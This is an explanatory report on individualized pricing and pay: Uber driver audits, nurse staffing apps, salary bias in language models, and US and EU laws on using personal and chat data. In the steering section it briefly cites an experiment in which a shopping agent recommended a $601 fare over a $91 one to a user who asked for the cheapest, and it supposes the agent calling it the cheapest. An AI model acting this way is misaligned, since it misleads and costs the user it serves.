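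Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the study's figures and that some of its claims were "totally false" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). The company said drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it and get a weekly summary of how much Uber kept. It also said its average share had been stable for several years but could vary between weeks and between drivers. A stable average is compatible with the audit, because Uber's share can still differ widely between trips.

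### Who lost, and how predictable pay became

Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues say the average fall was larger for this group than for all drivers. It looks smaller in the table, presumably because the group's figures are not adjusted for inflation.

Drivers whose pay rose and drivers whose pay fell had earned similar amounts before 2023. The later gap between them is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it looks, because the researchers grouped drivers by whether their pay went up or down, and those groups would have separated even if the changes were due to luck. The groups did not clearly differ in hours worked or years of experience. Drivers whose pay rose tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

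Drivers also complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance, duration and time of day, and had it predict pay in another year. A perfect prediction scores 1, guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

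| Trips used for training | Trips predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | -54.02 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

The collapse in the second row may come partly from Uber's records rather than from pay, because Uber changed what some of its data fields meant in February 2022 and again a year later. Binns and colleagues interpret the collapse as a sign that drivers' experience from 2022 became useless in 2023, and say that data from before 2022 also predicted later pay poorly. But a model trained on trips from 2017 did well on 2023, which is hard to explain if the new system had made all earlier experience useless.

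By 2024, someone with enough recent data could predict pay about as well as ever. But no individual driver has 258 people's records, so a driver would have taken much longer than the model to learn the new pattern.

### Did Uber use personal data?

The audit does not show whether Uber set anyone's pay from data about them, but it offers weak evidence against large personal adjustments. A model that predicted pay from trip details scored 0.89 when trained and tested on trips from 2024, compared with 0.86 for 2022, before the new system. If Uber had started basing much of a driver's pay on a personal profile, the score should have fallen.

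This test could easily miss small adjustments, because distance and duration account for most of the variation in pay. Suppose trips pay £15 on average, with a standard deviation of £8. If Uber paid half its drivers 5 per cent less for the same trips, the score would fall by less than 0.01. Those drivers could still lose more than £1,000 over a year of full-time work.

Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the pricing system's effect on hourly pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed around the same time as the system did. The 258 drivers in the audit were also volunteers, out of about 100,000 in the UK, and people with a grievance may be more likely to sign up.

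Uber's public statements about personalization have differed over time. In December 2021, more than a year before the UK change, it called suggestions that it varied prices by profiling users "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". In February 2024, its chief executive told investors that the company was now making estimates for every trip "based on the driver". He said it was targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

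Choosing which driver sees a trip is steering, and it can help drivers as well as the company. For example, Uber could offer a trip towards the suburbs to a driver who usually finishes work there. That driver might accept less than any other driver would. It is unclear from the chief executive's remark whether Uber would then lower the pay.

A direct test would compare what Uber offers different drivers for the same trip at the same moment. Two brothers tried something close to this in 2023 by opening the app in the same room. WFDD (2023) reported that they saw nearly identical jobs, but the app offered one of them slightly more, and neither knew why. Uber could have been using personal data, or testing random prices as Instacart did with groceries. Repeating the comparison with many pairs of drivers would show whether the same kind of person kept getting the lower offer. The FTC could also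 ask Uber, which is one of the companies in its current inquiry.

### What drivers told Dubal

The law professor Veena Dubal believes that ride companies personalize pay. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), she uses "algorithmic wage discrimination" to mean paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas based on detailed data about location, behaviour, supply, demand or other factors. This definition is broader than individualized pay because it includes paying a driver more just for being in a busy part of town.

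Dubal spent more than eight years interviewing Uber and Lyft drivers, mostly around San Francisco, and attending their meetings and protests. The drivers were organising against the companies, so they were probably less satisfied than most. But the research covers details that payment records would not include, such as what the app showed drivers and how they responded.

Uber drivers could see some differences between their pay offers on their phones. Uber offered bonuses called quests, such as an extra $50 to $200 for completing 100 rides in a week. Not everyone got an offer, and the amounts differed. Drivers in the same area also saw different surge rates, the extra pay for working where demand is high. This is good evidence that pay offers varied between individuals, but it doesn't show what the offers were based on.

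Other claims were drivers' guesses about the company's motives. One driver, Domingo, had finished 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus. He waited 45 minutes in a popular area for the last one, and suspected that the app was giving rides to drivers who were further from their bonus. Similar complaints came up 28 times in Dubal's interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022.

Uber would save $100 if a driver in that position gave up and went home, so the suspicion is reasonable. But long waits also happen by chance. If waits were random and averaged 15 minutes, about one in twenty would last 45 minutes or more, and people would remember the ones that put a bonus at risk. Domingo said there was no way to verify the suspicion. Uber could check by comparing the waits of drivers who are one ride short with those of other drivers nearby.

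Workers' hourly earnings can differ even when a company does not calculate pay individually. A study co-written by Uber's chief economist found that women drivers earned about 7 per cent less than men, even though neither the pay formula nor the allocation of rides depended on gender. It attributed the gap to factors such as experience with the app and driving speed. Dubal replies that Uber designed the system that rewards those things, so the gap is not simply the result of drivers' choices. This is a good objection to the system, but it concerns a single formula that favours some people rather than a separate wage for each person.

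The TUC, the UK's federation of trade unions, goes further and says that dynamic pay works by "continually probing what rates workers will accept". A company could do this without knowing anything about a driver's life, by lowering its offers until the driver starts refusing them. The driver's record of acceptances would show roughly the lowest pay they would accept, which they might have stated outright in a chat with an AI assistant. The TUC cites the audit by Binns and colleagues in support, but the audit did not test for probing.

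### Nurses, bids and debts

Staffing apps let hospitals and nursing homes in the United States hire nurses for single shifts. For *Uber for Nursing* (2024), Wells and Ustek Spilda interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants who use the apps. They report that an app can pay two nurses different amounts for working in the same hospital at the same hour.

The apps ShiftKey and Clipboard Health find out how little nurses would accept by having them bid for shifts. Each nurse names an hourly rate, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose three nurses would take a shift for $20, $24 and $28 an hour. If the first nurse knows roughly what the others would accept, she can bid just under $24 and earn nearly $4 an hour more than her minimum. A company that knew her minimum could offer her the shift at $20 without an auction. After enough auctions, the company might be able to infer her minimum from her bids.

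Before costs, these apps often pay more than ordinary jobs. The nurses in the study reported an average of $59 an hour, compared with $45.42 for employed nurses nationally, and nursing assistants reported $22, compared with $18.33. But most of the apps treat them as self-employed, so they pay for their own uniforms and get no sick pay. One nursing assistant in Pennsylvania averaged $23 an hour on ShiftKey, which fell to about $13 after fees and other costs.

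The most serious allegation is that apps pay nurses less if they are in debt. The wording of this claim varies a lot:

| Source | Claim |
|---|---|
| Wells and Ustek Spilda, online version | Apps "may" use credit card or other debt to determine pay |
| Nurse.org article | Some platforms use data brokers to find nurses' debts, and offer lower wages to those who owe most |
| AI Now Institute | Companies "can" use signs of financial trouble, such as a payday loan, to infer how little someone would accept |
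| Wells's testimony to Congress | Opaque pay "could" enable wages based on personal data |

The strongest version of the claim is in *Nurses Sound Alarm as 'Uber for Nursing' Apps Push to Deregulate Healthcare*, a Nurse.org article that attributes it to the 2024 study. The study's online version and Wells's later testimony (2026, in *On Call for America*) are more cautious, and neither names an app that bought such data or a nurse whose pay it lowered. The practice is technically possible and would be profitable in theory, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it happens. Clipboard Health and ShiftKey did not immediately reply when Fortune (2026) asked about a later report's criticisms of their pay systems.

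AI Now Institute's later report, *Uber for Nursing* (2026), has better evidence that hospitals vary pay by shift. The staffing company CareRev advertises a tool called Smart Rates, which recommends hourly pay based on "market demand and past performance". A manager at Mercy, which has 51 hospitals, said the chain uses AI to offer the most money where and when the need is greatest.

Another administrator said that without the tool, "we would probably blanket a pay increase for whoever picked up a shift". The firm with five workers faced the same cost when it wanted to hire one more. Varying pay by shift saves money by avoiding some of these raises, and it doesn't use any information about individual nurses.

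### What pay software can do

Employers outside the gig economy could buy similar tools. In *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, published by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón reviewed 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers. They judged that 20 of them sold products with a high risk of leading to what they call surveillance pay. Five of these companies focus on customer service, four on health care, one on delivery, and one on manufacturing. The other nine sell to many industries.

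Sixteen of the 20 companies connect their products to payroll or personnel systems, so a score could affect pay without anyone typing it in. Dubal and Negrón name large firms that use some of these tools, including Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive, but they did not observe anyone's pay. They write that some products "very likely" lead to automatic wage calculations, and that they "suspect" customers use other products to design pay structures. A firm they name might use its software only to schedule shifts or coach staff.

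Most of the features described in the review measure performance, such as how quickly someone works or how satisfied customers are. Paying people for results can be unfair if the measurements are wrong, and workers often have no way to check them. But the review gives little evidence that the products estimate the lowest wage a worker would accept.

Employers that do this are also difficult to count. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, software that sets wages is rarely a separate product and usually consists of rules within scheduling and payroll systems, such as an automatic deduction or a bonus threshold. A survey of employers about their use of AI to set wages could therefore miss many of them.

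Some of the products analyse conversations, including software sold by Uniphore, and Level AI makes tools for call centres. An employer could use such tools to score how a worker speaks to customers and then base a bonus on the score. The score would come from a record of the worker's job, not from what the worker had told an AI assistant about their rent or job search.

None of this research documents a recruiting chatbot or workplace assistant passing on information from someone's chats to help set their pay. A dispute at IBM in Japan shows how hard it can be for workers to find out what data an AI system uses. In 2020, unionised employees said that the company would not explain how AI helped to evaluate them and decide their raises. According to Fordham Law News, IBM eventually agreed in a settlement to tell the union which 40 categories of data the system used.

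### Hiding past pay from employers

Many US states and cities forbid employers from asking applicants what they used to earn. These salary-history bans remove one personal fact from a pay negotiation, so they are the closest real-world parallel to keeping chat histories from employers.

In the earlier bargaining example, a firm paid $21 an hour to a worker who could earn $12 elsewhere and $25 to one who could earn $20. Suppose two applicants earn $12 and $20 in their current jobs. If a ban leaves the firm knowing only that the average is $16, it offers both of them $23. The lower-paid applicant gains $2 an hour and the other loses $2, so the ban makes a large difference to both without changing average pay.

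The better-paid applicant can undo this by volunteering their salary. The firm would then pay them $25 and could guess that anyone who stays silent earns less. Ali and colleagues found the same problem with buyers who can choose whether to reveal their data. A study of these bans therefore has to look separately at people with low and high past pay, and find out who volunteers their salary anyway. An employer with access to applicants' chats might learn their past pay without asking or waiting for them to volunteer it.

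### Salaries suggested by language models

A manager who asks a language model what to offer an applicant may get an answer that depends on irrelevant facts about the person. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, using 2,484 anonymous résumés. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

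All five models gave the male versions higher salaries on average in both roles, by between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

Besides having different names and pronouns, the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic". To separate these effects, the researchers ran a further test on 300 résumés with four of the models. The male-coded words raised the estimate for every model in both roles. A male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four of the eight combinations of model and role, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

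Chat histories contain far more self-description than a résumé, so if a few adjectives can change a suggested salary, months of conversations might change it more. However, some of the models, including GPT-3.5, were old by November 2026, and no employer made an offer based on the estimates.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) found that the suggested figure also depends on who is asking. The researchers submitted 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT, asking for an opening salary offer for a new graduate joining Google. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and subject, and whether the question came from the graduate or the manager.

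Changing the pronouns made a statistically significant difference in all four versions of ChatGPT, but a smaller one than changing the university or subject. The largest gaps were between versions and between the two sides of the negotiation. An employer and an applicant who both trust ChatGPT could therefore start with different ideas of a fair salary, even if neither has any private information about the other.

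Neither study tested facts that would let an employer pay someone less because they need the job, such as being behind on rent or having no other offers. Researchers could add a sentence stating one of these facts to half of the prompts and compare the salaries that a model suggests to the employer.

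## Which laws restrict individualized prices, and do they cover chat data?

The United States has no national ban on individualized prices. New York requires sellers to disclose them, and Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and the city of Seattle have banned them, at least for some products. New York State's legislature and New York City's council have also passed bans, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026.

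The New York rules define personal data broadly enough to include what people tell an AI assistant. They are less clear about private discounts, and they don't seem to cover steering.

### New York's disclosure law

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. A seller that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Countdown to Data Privacy Day 2026* explains that the notice must appear wherever the seller shows the price, including in offers and advertisements. Sellers that display the notice can keep using personal data to set prices.

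The law covers goods and services for personal, family or household use, according to Data Protection Report's *New York's algorithmic pricing law* (2025). It would not have applied to ZipRecruiter's experiments, because the customers were employers. The law exempts insurers and some other financial companies, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025).

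The state's attorney general, Letitia James, enforces the law and can seek up to $1,000 per violation. Shoppers can report a missing notice to her office but can't sue under it themselves. In January 2026, her office sent Instacart a letter demanding more details about its price tests, according to Swant.

Retailers challenged the law as a violation of their right to free speech. A federal court upheld it, reasoning that the notice was "plainly factual", according to The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*.

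A shopper who has told a shop's AI assistant their budget can't learn from the notice whether the budget affected the price, or whether other people are paying more or less. A cautious company could also put the notice on every price, which would make it almost useless for finding out who is setting individual prices.

### The FTC's proposed policy

The FTC wants sellers across the country to disclose more than New York requires. Its proposed policy statement of 19 August 2026 relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

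One of the FTC's examples is a grocery chain that charges a delivery customer more for milk because data show that several children live in the household. Suppose this customer pays $5 and most others pay $4. Under the FTC's test, not disclosing the difference is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The chain's silence would probably meet that test, because a parent who assumes that everyone pays $5 has less reason to check another shop.

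The FTC could also argue that the price is unfair. It would have to show that the extra dollar is a substantial injury, that customers can't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to customers or competition don't outweigh it. In the FTC's view, customers may be unable to avoid a higher price if the seller hides how it set that price, and any benefits of individual prices don't depend on secrecy.

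To meet the FTC's standard, a seller would have to disclose that the price is personalized, the basis for it, and the types of data behind it. The FTC thinks telling customers only that a price is "specially selected" would probably mislead them. It would probably accept a clear notice that the price reflects an estimate of the customer's willingness to pay, based on purchases made through the same account. New York's notice discloses neither the basis for the price nor the types of data, so a shop that displays only that notice might not meet the FTC's standard.

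Under the proposal, a company may also violate Section 5 if it bases prices on personal data without properly checking that people agreed to have the data collected for that purpose. This could matter for conversations like those the Urban VPN extension copied. A furniture shop that bought a label marking someone as needing a sofa this month would have to find out where the label came from. If it came from an extension whose privacy policy mentioned only "marketing analytics", the shop could hardly claim that the person had agreed to have their conversations collected for setting prices.

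Five of the FTC's seven examples involve things people might well tell an AI assistant about: the children in their household, being unable to leave home for food, travelling to a funeral, a medical emergency, or recently being the victim of a crime. The FTC doesn't mention AI assistants in these examples, but its argument doesn't depend on where the data come from.

The argument depends on what customers expect. The FTC asks for disclosure only where people reasonably believe that prices don't vary with their personal data, which excludes markets such as insurance and credit. If individualized prices became common and well known in groceries too, a grocer could argue that failing to disclose them no longer misled anyone. A shop might already try this argument about prices its chatbot quotes, since some customers would expect to haggle with a chatbot.

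The proposed policy statement would have limited force even if the FTC adopted it. It would not bind anyone, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing law. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and consumers can't sue under that section. Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the FTC lacks the authority to ban personalized pricing "in all circumstances", and the agency takes no position on whether some individual prices are unfair even with full disclosure. The public could comment until 25 September 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

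Local prosecutors have already challenged individualized prices without a law specific to them. In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit in which several California district attorneys accused it of showing customers lower prices in the car park than inside the store (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026). California's attorney general is now examining how the state's privacy law applies to individualized prices (WilmerHale, *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*, 2026).

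### The European Union's disclosure rule

The European Union has required a similar notice since May 2022, under an amendment to its Consumer Rights Directive. Before a consumer buys something online, the seller has to tell them if it used automated decision-making to personalize the price. As in New York, the seller doesn't have to disclose which data it used or whether the price is higher than other people's. The requirement doesn't apply to ordinary dynamic pricing.

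The rule does not apply to passenger transport, such as flights and rides. Under this rule, a German who buys headphones from a shop that sets individual prices should get a notice, but an airline that sets individual fares doesn't have to give one.

### States and cities with bans

In early June 2026, New York was about to become the third state to ban individual prices for certain products and services, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. By November, New York's governor still hadn't signed the bill, but Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey had bans, George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley. Seattle's ban became law in October.

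ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All* reports that California's bill had passed the state Assembly by June. In November, Slover did not name California among the states with bans, so the bill had probably not become law by then.

Swant reports that members of Congress have proposed national bans. Senators Ruben Gallego, Kirsten Gillibrand and Cory Booker introduced a bill in 2025 that would forbid individual prices based on surveillance data, with an exception for loyalty discounts. Greg Casar's proposal in the House would stop algorithms from setting individual prices altogether. Neither bill appears to have become law by August 2026, when the FTC wrote that Congress had not given it the power to ban the practice outright.

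### New York's two bans

New York State's One Fair Price Act would forbid sellers from offering customers different prices for the same goods or services if an algorithm that uses personal data sets those prices, even in part. "Bona fide" discounts are exempt, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). Sellers could use dynamic pricing that doesn't rely on consumers' personal data, but they would have to disclose it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). As first introduced, the bill also let individuals sue over violations, according to Open States' *S 8623* (2025).

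Both houses passed the bill on 4 June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on it. *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (Clark, 2026) reports that Hochul was still deciding on 19 November. On 18 November, a state business group had launched a six-figure campaign against the bill and the similar one in New York City.

Hochul could also sign the bill in exchange for changes, which supporters worry might weaken it. Clark (2026) explains in *Full list* that the governor negotiates these changes with lawmakers, who agree to pass them the following year, although Smalley describes governors as amending bills on their own. The exemption for discounts could therefore change after Hochul signs.

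New York City's council passed its own ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November 2026. Kim (2026) reports in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* that the bill covers sales online and in shops. Its definition of the practice is almost the same as the state's, and it also exempts bona fide discounts. The bill applies to service providers as well as sellers, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), so it could reach a company that supplies a shop with pricing software or an AI assistant.

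Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote. Under the city's charter, the bill becomes law if he neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days.

The city's consumer department could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. If a shop gained $5 from every illegal price, the maximum fine on one sale in 200 would cancel out the gain. In July, the trade group NetChoice objected that the bill as introduced also allowed private lawsuits, which it said would create "a litigation risk on every transaction". The summary of the version sent to the mayor describes enforcement only by the department.

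Businesses also object to having two sets of rules in one city. The Partnership for New York City calls this an "untenable dual-compliance burden" in its *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing*. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, who worked on the city bill, hopes that companies required to change their prices for New York will do the same in the rest of the country. Whether buyers would gain from this depends on how the rules affect ordinary prices as well as individualized ones.

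### Does a conversation count as personal data?

New York's disclosure law and the One Fair Price Act both define personal data as anything that identifies a particular consumer or device, or could reasonably be linked to one, directly or indirectly. Almost anything a person types to an AI assistant should meet that definition, because the message is linked to their account if they have signed in, and even if they haven't, the assistant has to send its reply to a particular device.

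The state ban's definition of personal data probably also covers conclusions a company draws from a conversation. Wilson Sonsini's examples of such data include a household's inferred size, a person's purchase history and their income. An AI model's estimate that someone would pay $200 for headphones is the same kind of information if the seller can connect it to that person or their device.

The state ban probably covers personal data that customers volunteer, because it makes a specific exception for some location data that they knowingly share. That exception would be unnecessary if volunteered data never counted. So if a customer tells a shop's chatbot that they need a heater tonight, the shop probably can't use that information to raise the price.

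Because the definition includes devices, it also covers facts that don't identify a person, such as the battery level of a rider's phone. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower's claim that a ride company charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

The same reasoning could apply to the tracking labels in ChatGPT ads. In the earlier example, a hotel raised its price for everyone who clicked an ad aimed at urgent travellers. The hotel's website would read the label from one visitor's browser and use it to choose that visitor's price, so the price would probably count as individualized, even though the hotel never saw a conversation and could say that the label identified an ad and not a person.

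A literal reading would also cover some group prices. In 2025, a San Francisco reporter found that prices for the same New York hotel rooms changed with the browser's location and were lower for people in Phoenix and the Midwest. Even if everyone in a city saw the same price, the booking site would need the location of each visitor's device to select the price to show.

### How the rules would apply to four cases

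No court appears to have ruled on cases like the four in the table. The answers are interpretations of the rules' wording, and a court or agency could disagree. The answers also assume that New York's two bans take effect as passed.

| Case | New York's disclosure law | New York's state and city bans | FTC's proposed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot raises a price after a customer mentions urgency | Notice required | Banned | Probably illegal without full disclosure |
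| A conversation triggers a private discount | Notice probably required | Unclear | Possibly illegal without full disclosure |
| An assistant lists expensive products first | No notice required | Allowed | Not covered, but false claims about the list could be illegal |
| Two software agents agree a price that no person sees | Unclear | Probably banned if the seller uses data it can link to the buyer | Unclear |

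### A price that rises when the customer is in a hurry

Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that their boiler has broken and they need a heater tonight. The chatbot quotes $110 for a heater that other people can buy for $90. Both New York bans would cover this, because an algorithm has used personal data to charge one customer more for the same product.

This case is also the closest to the FTC's example. If a hotel can't secretly charge more because it infers that a guest is going to a funeral, a shop presumably can't do so because a customer mentioned an emergency. Under the FTC's proposal, the shop would have to explain that it based the price on what the customer said about needing the heater urgently, and few shops would want to display that next to a price.

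The shop could still charge $20 for same-day delivery if everyone paid the same fee for it, because the extra money would pay for a different service. The bans also wouldn't cover a price that an employee chose without software after reading the conversation. But they would apply if the employee approved a price that software had suggested, because they cover any price set even partly by an algorithm.

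A shop could try to disguise the increase as dynamic pricing by raising the price to $110 for everyone for a few hours, as in *Discreet Personalized Pricing*. This would probably still be illegal under the state ban, which allows dynamic pricing only if the algorithm doesn't use personal data, but the city or state would need the company's records to prove a violation. Random price tests like those Instacart described don't use personal data, so the bans should allow them.

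### A private discount

Now suppose the heater costs $110 for everyone, and the chatbot offers $20 off to a customer who says they are also looking at another shop. New York's disclosure law applies to offers and promotional material as well as list prices, so the shop would probably have to show the notice with the discount.

Whether the bans allow the discount depends on what "bona fide" means. The city council gives two-for-one deals, loyalty programmes, and reductions for veterans and students as examples of "legitimate and transparent" discounts. Customers can find out how to qualify for all of these. The heater discount has no published rule, and a customer who didn't mention the other shop would never know it existed.

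A more generous interpretation is that a discount is bona fide if the list price is real. That would allow the heater discount as long as many people paid $110. It would rule out the earlier coupon example, where the seller raised its list price to $100 and four of the five buyers got private coupons. The FTC cites a 1965 Supreme Court decision that makes a similar distinction. The court said sellers deceive people if they falsely claim that a product ordinarily sells for an inflated price, even when the reduced price is what the product is worth.

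The business group campaigning against the state bill argues that its wording would stop companies from giving some customers discounts based on their personal data. Clark reports that James's office, which helped write the bill, disputes this. If the group is right, the bill would be harder to get around, because a shop couldn't raise its list price and then send everyone a different coupon. It would also ban some discounts that leave everyone at least as well off as before.

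Google's Direct Offers would be a good test, because the retailer and Google's AI together determine who pays less. The city's bill covers service providers, so both companies might have to show that the discount was bona fide. Google's rule against higher prices on its own service would not be enough to show that, because the retailer could still raise its list price.

The FTC would care more about whether the shop misled the customer. If the chatbot calls the $20 discount a thank-you for past purchases when the real reason is that the customer mentioned another shop, that could be deceptive. Even "a special price for you" might not be enough, since the FTC thinks a similar phrase leaves out important information.

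### A list that starts with expensive products

New York's rules are about prices. If an assistant shows one customer a $60 thermometer first and another a $20 one, but both customers could buy either thermometer at those prices, nobody has received an individual price. The shop wouldn't need to display the notice, and neither ban would apply.

Steering is harder to distinguish from pricing when several sellers offer the same product on one website. Suppose one seller charges $20 for a thermometer and another charges $25 for the same one. The website uses personal data to show new parents only the $25 offer and everyone else only the $20 offer. The website could argue that it only chooses which offers to display, since neither seller uses personal data to set its price. A court might not accept this, because the effect on a new parent is the same as that of an individual price.

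The FTC's January 2025 study described a hypothetical new parent who sees more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results (ABC News, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, 2026). None of the seven examples in the proposed policy involves rankings. Section 5 could still apply if the company lied about the list. Suppose a customer asked for the cheapest fare and a company's assistant recommended a $601 ticket over a $91 one, as an agent did in Priyanshu and colleagues' experiment. If the assistant also called the $601 ticket the cheapest, it could mislead the customer about something that obviously mattered to them.

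### A price that two agents agree

New York's disclosure law requires wording that an average consumer can easily see and understand, which makes little sense if no person sees the price before the sale. For example, if someone tells their shopping agent to buy a heater for up to $150, and it agrees on $110 with a shop's software, the buyer sees only a charge on their card.

The shop could send the notice to the agent in a form that software can read. A court might count this as telling the buyer, since notice to a human agent often counts legally as notice to the person they represent. Or it might decide that the buyer has to see the notice themselves. Swant asked the law's sponsor, State Senator Rachel May, how the law applies to tools like Google's, and asked a spokesperson for the attorney general how the office interprets it. Neither gave a specific answer.

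The bans don't have this problem, because they apply to the prices a seller offers, whether or not anyone reads them. A price can break them only if the shop's software used data it could link to the buyer. If the agent has connected the buyer's loyalty account, the shop has clearly identified a customer. If the agent shops anonymously from a server shared with thousands of others, the shop may have nothing it could reasonably link to one person or device. In that case, the shop could charge the agent more for asking about urgent delivery without breaking either ban.

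Read literally, the bans could also stop a shopping agent from haggling for a lower price for its user. If the agent has identified its user and the shop's software changes the price in response to the agent's messages, the final price would be illegal whenever it differed from what other customers paid. A court might instead treat a reduction from a real list price as a bona fide discount.

The FTC's approach would rely more on the agent. The FTC says people who know a price is personalized can try another retailer or use private browsing. An agent could do the same in seconds, but only if the shop discloses how it set the price and the agent uses that information for the buyer's benefit.

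## Which laws limit individualized pay and the reuse of conversations?

US states have restricted individualized wages less than individualized prices. None appears to have banned employers from setting pay with personal data, although Colorado's legislature passed a ban in May 2026. The laws that apply to pay software mostly give workers information and a chance to object.

Data protection law in the European Union would make it hard to use someone's private chats to set a price or a wage. American privacy laws restrict companies less, especially when people talk to a company's own chatbot.

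### Colorado's vetoed ban

Colorado lawmakers first tried to ban individualized prices and wages together in a 2025 bill. DoorDash, Verizon and United Airlines reportedly opposed it, according to Swant. A House committee shelved the bill on 22 April 2025, as Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25-1264* (2025) records.

A second version passed the Senate 19 to 15 and the House 41 to 23, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 2 June 2026.

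The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* (2026) would have stopped companies from using software to set pay if "surveillance data" played more than an incidental part. The term covered personal information that a company observed, inferred or bought, including someone's financial circumstances. An employer that bought data that labeled an applicant as behind on rent could not have used it to offer $16 an hour instead of $20. If the applicant had mentioned the overdue rent to the employer's own recruiting chatbot, a court might have had to decide whether reading a message counts as observing the person who wrote it.

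The bill covered employees and contractors, but not government workers. Its definition of wages included task assignments that directly affect earnings, so it would have restricted some steering too. For example, a ride-hailing company could not have used drivers' debts to decide who got the best-paid trips.

Employers could still have based pay on seniority, performance or other data directly related to the job, if they told workers what data the software used and how. These exceptions would not have covered every harmless use of personal data. In the earlier example of five workers, learning who had a rival offer let the firm pay them $24 without cutting anyone else's wage. A rival offer isn't about seniority or the job's tasks, so the firm could not have used software to set pay this way.

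Polis made a similar objection about prices, writing that the bill "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices", as The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. That was partly true, although the bill allowed public discounts, loyalty schemes and refunds for unhappy customers. He also objected that it covered technology that "incidentally influences" a price or wage. This objection fits the text less well, because the bill excluded incidental factors. Polis will have left office by next session, when one of the sponsors, Javier Mabrey, has promised to bring the bill back, according to Common Dreams.

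### Bills in other states

The New York State Senate's *S. 8872* (2026) would ban "algorithmic wage-setting" based on surveillance data. The bill would set a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, counted separately for each employee, and let workers sue for at least $3,000. But it would cover only employees, so a company could avoid it by using contractors.

The bill also has an exception that would let employers that disclose how their software works base individual wages on "differences in the cost to the employees of providing labor". The drafters may have had travel or equipment in mind, but the cost of working is a large part of what determines the lowest wage a person will accept. An employer might argue that it can pay a parent with free childcare less than one who needs a babysitter, which is close to what the bill is meant to prevent.

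The bill was still in committee in spring 2026, according to LegiList's *S 8872* (2026). A similar Illinois proposal went back to the House Rules Committee in March, as the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4987* (2026) shows.

Maryland banned some individualized grocery prices in 2026, but a separate bill covering wages apparently got no further than a hearing. The Maryland Department of Labor told lawmakers it would need new staff, training and procedures to investigate complaints, because terms such as "surveillance data" were complex and new. A worker who suspects an employer used their debts to set their pay would have little to put in a complaint, so an agency would need to be able to examine the software.

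### Rules that give workers notice

The table shows the main rules that lawmakers or regulators have already adopted.

| Rule | When duties start | Who it covers | What it requires when software affects pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's automated-decision law | 1 January 2027 | Employees and applicants | Notice, and an explanation and possible human review if the outcome is bad for the worker |
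| California's automated-decision rules | 1 January 2027 for existing systems | Employees, applicants and contractors | Notice, and a right to opt out with large exceptions |
| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 | People who work through digital platforms | Limits on data, explanations and human review |

Polis signed Colorado's law on 14 May 2026, less than three weeks before vetoing the ban, according to Ogletree Deakins. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer must tell people before software materially influences a decision about their pay. If the outcome is bad for the worker, the employer has 30 days to describe the software's role and explain how to find out which kinds of personal data it used. The worker can then ask a person to reconsider, though the employer must agree only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

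Workers can correct false facts, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Suppose software reads that someone is behind on rent and predicts that they would accept $16 an hour. They can have the claim about their rent corrected if it is false, but they have no right to correct the prediction, even if they would never work for $16.

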